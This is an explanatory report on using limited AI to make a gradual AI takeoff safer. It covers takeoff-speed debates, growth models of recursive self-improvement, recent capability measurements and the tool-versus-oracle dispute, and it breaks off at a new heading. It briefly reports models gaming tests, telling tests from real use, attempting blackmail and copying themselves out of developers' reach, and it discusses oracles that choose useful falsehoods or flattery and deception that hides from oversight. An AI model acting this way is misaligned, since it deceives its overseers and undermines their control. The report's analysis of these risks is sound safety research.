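# Using limited AI to make a gradual takeoff safer

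## What takeoff and limited AI mean, and how the strategy is supposed to work

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and whether people will stay in control throughout. Some of them, mostly in AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing severe harm), hope the takeoff will be gradual. Before the strongest systems arrive, they want people to use weaker or deliberately restricted ones to do safety research, check what stronger systems do, or become more capable themselves. Limited AI is an umbrella term for these restricted systems. Developers can limit the range of subjects a system covers, its freedom to act, or its level of ability, and proposals differ considerably in which of these they limit.

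### Soft and hard takeoff

A soft, or gradual, takeoff takes years, and weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. A hard, or sudden, takeoff takes days to months, with little warning from weaker systems. Writers differ on these timescales. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, allows decades for a soft takeoff and as little as minutes for a hard one. A takeoff might be soft because learning needs more computing power than the available hardware supplies, or because the AI has to wait for feedback from the real world. It might be hard because of an overhang, meaning a stock of unused resources (such as chips) that a new system could absorb at once, or because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up improvements to AI.

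The distinction is one of degree, as Brian Tomasik notes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He suspects that duration matters less in practice than whether a few developers of a single system or society as a whole determines the outcome.

Many writers call a soft takeoff "slow", which misleads people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word confuses how smooth progress is with how soon it comes. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development from early on, so the strongest systems could arrive sooner than if progress jumped at the end. A soft takeoff may still be fast compared with the pace at which legislatures act.

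Speed matters because of the alignment problem. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a highly capable AI system does what its developers intend, especially when its work is too difficult for them to check. The worst outcome is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from 13 countries, described behaviour that undermines control as a difficult practical problem for safety testing. Models exploit loopholes in tests and can often distinguish a test from real use. In controlled experiments, some have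 attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves out of their developers' reach.

Researchers could find such failures during a soft takeoff in systems too weak to do lasting damage and work on remedies, whereas in a hard takeoff the first serious failure might come from a system that nobody can stop.

### How developers train a model

Several proposals for limited AI are about how to train models. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by running examples through it, measuring the errors, and changing the weights to make the errors smaller.

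Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text to estimate P(next word | all the words so far), and training raises the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next. (The units are often fragments of words.) A predictor is a model trained only to estimate how probable events or observations are. Conditioning a predictor means asking it what follows given some observation, for example by writing that observation into the prompt.

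Two further kinds of training usually follow. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use by training it on a smaller, selected dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as having the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and penalises the rest, which shifts the model's weights towards whatever earns reward. People who hope for safe predictors are wary of reinforcement learning because it trains the model to achieve a result rather than to predict data accurately.

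An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world in order to reach a goal. Developers now commonly build one by putting a model in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, stores its results and connects it to tools such as a web browser. The same model can therefore run as a chatbot on one website and as an agent on another. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language model running as a chatbot.

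### Three things to limit

Narrow AI is capable in one subject or task, whereas general AI is capable across most. For example, a protein-structure predictor, a program that computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is narrow AI, but it may outperform every human expert within its subject.

A route planner that only displays routes has a limit on agency. It computes the best way to the airport, but a person does the driving. An engineer could remove that limit by connecting the planner to the car's steering, without improving how it calculates routes.

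A weak general chatbot can discuss tax law, cooking and physics, but it isn't capable enough to be dangerous or to help a physicist much.

A system can have a strict limit in one of these respects and none in another, as the table shows. The entries are rough.

| System | Subject range | Agency | Level of ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | None; it returns a structure | Can exceed every human |
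| Route planner that displays routes | Narrow | None; the driver acts | Above most people |
| Weak general chatbot | General | Little; it answers questions | Low |
| Auction bidding bot | Narrow | Acts without supervision | Modest |
| Agent built on a leading language model | General | High | High in many subjects |

The bidding bot comes from Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. He considers systems with only one of the three the least problematic, and those with two more useful but also more dangerous and very hard to manage. He would not build systems with high levels of all three. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous too, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, which can act on its own. Limits on agency address loss of control much better than misuse, because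 a person who means harm can still use a restricted system. One of his worries is that AI could give anybody the kind of help that today takes the money to hire a team of chemists.

Researchers have also tried to put numbers on these dimensions. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds: a competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert one at the 90th and a virtuoso at the 99th, while a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a narrow virtuoso. Autonomy has a separate scale, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)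 explains, so a high performance score doesn't indicate how freely a system acts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying AI as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their alternative, which has five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. Their objection applies even to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor and the standard example of a narrow system. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the DeepMind grid that classifies AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. A promise to build only narrow AI therefore means little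 until someone defines how general a system can be and still count as narrow.

Limiting each part of an AI system also doesn't guarantee that the whole system is limited. Tomasik thought it plausible that broad AI could emerge from a lot of work on narrow AI, once people combined the parts in the right way. Aguirre proposes that engineers do this deliberately, combining components, none of them close to AGI, into a general and highly capable system whose workings people could still monitor. Whether that system counts as limited AI depends on whether the monitoring works.

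### The strategy as five premises

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives perhaps the clearest explanation of why anyone would want AI to help with the problem AI creates. It describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI does more of the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, AI that is safe to use helps people develop the next level of AI safely, judge the risks, and hold back when necessary, which in turn makes more capable AI safe to use. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

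The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He wants to reach it, stay there as long as possible, draw out the systems' useful abilities and do a great deal of safety work with them. He doubts that a sweet spot is guaranteed or that it would last.

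Carlsmith's systems do not have to be limited by design, since outside countermeasures may be enough to contain them. But building limits into the system can widen the sweet spot, because an AI that only answers questions might be safe to use at a level of ability where an agent would not be. The strategy depends on five premises.

1. A gradual takeoff leaves time. If strong systems follow weak ones within days, there is no period in which to use the weak ones. Even a soft takeoff is no guarantee of safety. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, it seems likelier on the whole to end well, but AI would by then have caused massive economic and social change before the gravest dangers arrived. Growth models and the record of recent AI progress are the evidence on this premise.

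2. Limited systems can be made useful before dangerous ones exist. The trouble is that usefulness and danger may grow out of the same abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones, and in an artificial task they found that a network sometimes needs broad training to learn a narrow skill. Two proposals test whether there is a way around this: Eric Drexler's AI services, which would automate research without a general agent, and the conditioning of predictive models to obtain safety research.

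3. The help improves safety research, oversight or human ability. Oversight here means people's ability to judge and correct what an AI system does, including work they could not do themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the assumption that AI will not stop improving at the level of the best humans, and concludes that safety work must take up new AI capabilities as they arrive, first as assistance and later by delegating complex research tasks. But the help has to go to safety in particular. Methods for overseeing very capable AI could also serve to build systems that people cannot monitor, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns. There are also duller ways to fail, and Carlsmith takes them very seriously in *Can we safely automate alignment research*: too little data, too little time, or too little money and computing power for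 the work. Experiments with AI assistance in alignment research and oversight test this premise directly. Attempts to augment human intelligence, through board games and genomic prediction, test it by another route. Some people, including the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as Carlsmith understands them, think enhanced humans must come first, because AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment work until they have made radical progress.

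4. The limits hold long enough. The longer the takeoff, the longer they have to hold, so the gradual pace that helps the strategy at the start also strains it. Fine-tuning can restore an ability that developers left out, and a scaffold can turn a model that answers into one that acts. Customers like systems that act. Developers released agents at a sharply rising rate in 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* ranks OpenClaw, a software project for running AI agents, and its offshoots as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The dispute over tool AI and oracles (systems that leave action to people or only answer questions) is largely about this premise. So is Scientist AI, a plan for a predictor with no stake in outcomes, and so are experiments in making a capable model narrow and keeping it narrow.

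5. Others do not build unlimited systems first. A careful laboratory gains little if a careless one gets to a dangerous system sooner. Carlsmith makes the point in the discussion of *AI for AI safety*: one actor may be cautious enough and good at judging risk while another is not. Rules that keep AI limited, or slow its progress, are meant to secure this premise. A limited system might also make it less demanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes the idea of a non-agentic AI as a guardrail, which would check each action that an agent proposes and block it if the estimated risk of harm is too high. A developer could then run an agent with fewer limits behind a more limited checker, provided that the checker is good enough and that the developer chooses to install it.

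## Why a gradual takeoff might be safer, and whether this one is gradual

### The explosion argument and its critics

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

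Good's argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but not to expect each cycle to bring faster progress than the last. If each improvement makes the next much harder to find, machines can keep designing better machines indefinitely while progress slows.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the matter on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from an unimpressive AI to an overwhelmingly capable one before anybody else caught up. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where Enrico Fermi's team piled up layers of uranium and graphite with little effect until each fission triggered, on average, slightly more than one other, and the reaction grew by itself. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms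 buy, copy and combine, so the whole economy advances together. He accepted that this advance could be fast. In an essay from the same year, he extrapolated from the arrival of farming and industry and suggested that the world economy might double within weeks after another such transition, but he doubted that one machine in one laboratory would cause this alone.

A decade later, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) offered a test that anyone could in principle check. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) For comparison, an economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%.

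Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he argues, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and bring almost as much economic growth and military power. He expects years, rather than months or decades, between AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year and AI that could raise it to 100%.

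Whether takeoff is gradual depends largely on whether "slightly worse" AI is also only slightly less useful. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him point to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies select for useful abilities at every step, so they are unlikely to miss such a large gain.

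A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. AI alone nearly doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary human growth supplied the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow. But three years before AI matched the entire human economy, it produced less than 4% as much. A government that waited for AI to show up clearly in the national accounts would have very little time.

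World output is a questionable measure in any case, because it depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. If superhuman systems arrive only a few years after the first economically important ones, the economy may not have time to double in between, however smoothly the technology improves. The test also only works if there is eventually a year in which output doubles, which an early catastrophe would prevent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects economic growth as a measure because he thinks the point of no return could, and probably will, come well before growth accelerates.

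There is little historical data to calibrate against. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of world economic output for earlier occasions when output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. The figures for prehistory were very sparse. In one case, output grew by $0.6 billion over 15,000 years, but a doubling required $1.8 billion, so the group had to assume linear growth to get a doubling time of 45,000 years.

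Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure suits the strategy in this report better than output does, because it covers roughly the period in which limited systems would be useful and the most dangerous ones would not yet exist. Unfortunately, nobody publishes a statistic for the percentage of tasks AI could automate.

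### When feedback speeds progress up

Current disputes mostly use a growth model from economics. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given stock of chips can do with it, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

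While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy equipment. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then amounts to more or better AI researchers, and the simplest assumption is that R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

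If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. Someone watching the first few doublings could easily fail to tell these two cases apart. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement in software, the growth rate has doubled in the first case and halved in the second. In the model, the accelerating case goes to infinity in finite time, because the ever shorter doubling times add up to about 15 times the first one, but real software would reach some limit before that.

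*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, illustrates the same race with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. At first, one AI writes a paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (two, six, eighteen), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (two, three, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an infinite series of them would fit into eight months.

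If r is below 1, progress fizzles instead of running away, but the takeoff could still be too fast for people to keep up. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI has just automated AI research and the first doubling of software takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year. They think this is very roughly in the same range as the current annual improvement from software and hardware combined, except that it would start from systems that can already do AI research. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

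*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses a related threshold, based on a reproduction number for improvements that resembles the one in Fermi's reactor. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A laboratory can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without crossing it, for example because companies are spending more. The pace of progress is therefore poor evidence for or against an explosion.

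### Estimates of the feedback

It is possible to estimate r before AI automates anything. If software has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the two exponents must have balanced, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of this kind, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
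| --- | --- |
| Image recognition, computing power needed for training | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very rough |

They got the last figure by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they warn readers not to trust it. The image recognition figure is more relevant, but it uses the number of published authors as a stand-in for research effort.

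Eth and Davidson's best guess from these estimates is that r is about 1 to 4. They adjust upwards because the historical data leave out improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds, and abilities that are new rather than merely cheaper. They then reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, while the supply of chips in their scenario is fixed. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that AI able to automate AI research would set off a software explosion if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened. Both adjustments are mostly judgement, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

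Training time might also slow the loop. If every new generation needs months in a data centre, research talent alone cannot speed it up. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adds further variables, including the initial speed-up from automated researchers and the distance to the limits of software. These matter because r shows only whether the growth rate is rising or falling. A large initial speed-up would be abrupt even if progress then slowed.

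The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software is convenient but doubtful, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace it with something measurable. They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training chips, and arrive at a product of three terms:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software on AI capability) > 1

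Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between computing power and index scores. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Claude Opus 4.7, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

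To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume the earlier model had roughly no effect on engineers' productivity, and for the present they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and human labour is only part of what goes into research.

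The margin is smaller than it looks, though. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has the whole range of AI software improving tenfold a year. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, which is below 9%. In the other direction, technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% a point. The conclusion therefore depends on which published estimates one uses. The average also covers a period in which AI's effect on research was growing, so the latest models probably do more per point than the average suggests. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a METR note by two of the Cunningham paper's authors, concludes that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

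Several bottlenecks could still cut an acceleration short. Some algorithms only help at large scale, so a better algorithm may be of little use without more chips to train on. AI may also speed up one part of the work and leave another untouched. If a training process has two necessary steps, nearly eliminating the computation needed for one still leaves all the computation needed for the other, and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as with making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

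They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate alone. This complicates any plan to make the takeoff safer by keeping AI narrow, since a system that is good only at AI research could still drive the feedback loop. Limiting the subjects an AI is good at slows the loop only if AI research is excluded.

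### Is gradual really safer?

Gradual progress might be safer partly because weaker systems would give warning signs. Each generation would differ only moderately from the last, so a remedy that worked on one would have a fair chance of working on the next, and there would be time to try another if it failed. Legislatures, regulators and courts also need time. Cunningham and colleagues write that a self-sustaining acceleration would likely cause institutions to fall behind and increase the risk from misaligned AI, because safeguards would have less time to catch up.

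Eth and Davidson give the example of AI regulation based on computing power. Many proposals use it to decide which models need scrutiny, since chips are easy to count. In a software explosion, the same number of chips would produce far more capable models within months, so a threshold set in units of computing power would soon be meaningless. Such rules work only if software improves slowly enough for officials to revise them.

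The argument for a gradual takeoff assumes that people use the extra time. So far, public reactions have not been especially well aimed at making AI safer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Those cancellations slow AI down somewhat, but they have little to do with whether a model is safe.

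A gradual takeoff also gives rivals time to copy the leader, so dangerous abilities reach more companies and governments, including the least careful. Agreeing on safety standards gets harder as the number of parties grows, and any of them may fear that caution will make it fall behind. A sudden takeoff by one laboratory would avoid this, but only if that laboratory was careful and had solved the alignment problem beforehand, with no chance to learn from mistakes. Nobody currently has a solution that would justify that risk. The worry about competitors is a better reason to pair a gradual takeoff with rules than to prefer a sudden one.

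A gradual takeoff doesn't necessarily keep power spread out, either. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that it could still give one group a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. The Industrial Revolution was slow by ordinary standards, yet it gave the countries that industrialised first power over much of the globe. The size of a leader's advantage depends on how much technology changes during its head start. If a 30-year lead would have been decisive at the pace of the industrial age, a three-year lead would be decisive when technology changes ten times faster. A takeoff at that faster pace could still last for years.

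Competitors can catch up with a leading company because researchers change jobs, spies steal designs, and companies that sell access to a model show others what is possible. But a company whose best systems do its own research could gain more by keeping them to itself, which would leave competitors fewer ways to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues expect that in an acceleration even small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in capability and power. Kokotajlo's argument means we can't assume that gradual progress alone will preserve a balance of power. It doesn't suggest that a sudden takeoff would be safer, since one group might end up dominant then too, with even less warning.

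A harder problem for the strategy is that some failures may appear only at high ability. Overseers cannot practise catching a competent deceiver on a system that is unable to deceive them. Worse, if developers keep correcting the misbehaviour they notice, they may end up with systems whose misbehaviour is hard to notice. A long series of successful corrections would then be misleading, because all of them took place below the level of ability at which the method fails. There is some evidence that researchers will get at least some warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that models can often tell a test from real use, which is one of the abilities that serious deception would require. Researchers found this ability in systems that people could still study and shut down, but it also makes later tests less trustworthy. Gradual progress helps with this kind of failure only to the extent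 that researchers can detect its components early and take them seriously.

Finally, a compute overhang builds up if researchers delay AI while chips continue to improve. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 that many at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, because starting soon would leave less of an overhang and a slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

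The argument for building AI soon relied on chips still being scarce, but OpenAI then did a great deal to increase the supply. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In Altman's defence, chips in use are not an overhang in the ordinary sense, and a company that uses them as they arrive gets no sudden jump from them.

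But chips can be switched from one use to another. According to Eth and Davidson, the computing power that trains a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. As soon as those copies are good enough to do AI research, a data centre that was busy with other work can run them as a large new research staff. This kind of overhang grows with the industry, even if nobody has paused. The switch has begun: OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Altman's preference for a slow takeoff remains reasonable, but the investment since 2023 has weakened his reason for thinking that an early start would produce one.

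Taken together, the objections give little reason to want a sudden takeoff. What they undermine is the idea that slowness protects anyone automatically.

### How fast is progress now?

World output is not close to doubling in four years, so by Christiano's test the takeoff has not visibly begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Yet AI systems are improving quickly on every direct measure. The longer they do so without visibly speeding up economic growth, the less likely it becomes that the economy will double gradually before the strongest systems arrive.

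METR's time horizon is the best-known direct measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's figures went from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and others are closer to four months, which is still an eightfold increase each year.

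So the trend became steeper around 2024. It is impossible to tell from these data whether it is still steepening, because METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models, and METR describes values above 16 hours as unreliable. Doing a person's job also requires more than succeeding half the time on tidy test tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Progress on the index seems to have sped up once, around April 2024, and then continued at a roughly constant rate.

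Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on what is driving the trend. They cite annual growth of four to five times in training compute and three times in algorithmic efficiency, or 12 to 15 times combined. If each increase by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 index points, the index should rise 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the observed rate. Ordinary growth in computing power and algorithms could therefore account for recent progress with no special boost from AI. This is weak evidence, because the same calculation predicts too fast a rise before 2024, and reliable figures for training compute since then are scarce. The calculation also can't separate out any algorithmic gains that AI has produced.

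Laboratories' own figures suggest faster change, at least inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's staff used chatbots for short code snippets in 2023 and now have agents that write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the company's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than its human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models from 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

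A chart from OpenAI shows a similar pattern. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the chart, guessed that the steep climb began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

None of these measures scientific progress. Lines of code are easy to produce in bulk, spending is an input, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its models led. People also judge their own productivity poorly. A 2025 METR trial found that experienced programmers were slower with AI assistance. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a good reason to discount surveys.

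METR has tried a more objective approach with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes the method. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took around 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised record. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then. A small contest with a long history of optimisation may leave unusually little room for improvement, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, the method compares the price of actual improvements, which matters more than the amount of code.

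Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In August 2025 METR asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions) whether the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median specialist gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the other two, since automation might not triple the pace if chips or experiments limit progress.

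Measurements up to early October 2026 indicate that AI progress is fast and sped up around 2024, and that the most general index has since risen in a nearly straight line. The use of AI inside AI companies has increased sharply, but it is still unknown whether that use produces enough extra research to make progress accelerate by itself. Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these.

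## Tool AI and oracles: the dispute over AI that only answers

### A map program as the model for advanced AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the suggestion can change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing if she takes the route, so it has no incentive to mislead her.

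Karnofsky described both kinds of system as working in two steps. Each first calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a dataset. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that score well, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software, and so choose which version of the second to build. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. *Tools versus agents*, another forum post, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If a tool displays both, a person can reject the first, but an agent might carry it out.

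Karnofsky believed that a general AI of this kind was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He also thought it could help so much with making AI safe that it would make earlier theoretical work on the problem moot. This is an early version of the strategy of using limited AI for safety research.

Yudkowsky replied that "only make suggestions" is very hard to turn into a program, though it sounds safe in English. A route is easy to display, but if the AI proposes a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, nobody can confirm this by looking at the sequence, so the AI has to explain itself. To pick, from many possible explanations, the one that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs, it has to model her and predict her reaction to each. This is already a search over consequences, much like an agent's, with sentences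 as the actions.

The failure then depends on how the program scores its explanations. It may choose a useful falsehood if it scores them by how good the outcome is, or flattery if it scores them by how happy the user is. Even accuracy is a risky target, since some statements come true only because somebody believed them.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the planning step would stay simple. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that beat humanity at such problems would have to invent new algorithms, so its programmers could not know in advance what plans it would consider. He also disputed that tools were the default, since factory robots, trading programs and the part of an operating system that allocates memory all act without human approval. He left open whether tool AI might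 be the best plan, but thought that building it safely would take largely the same expertise as building a safe agent.

A defender of tools can answer that engineers should build one component to find the answer and another to display it in a fixed format, and should never score the display by its effect on the reader. A map program works this way, and so could many scientific tools. But the separation breaks down if developers train the whole system on people's reactions to its answers, as they later did with chatbots.

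### What an oracle can still answer

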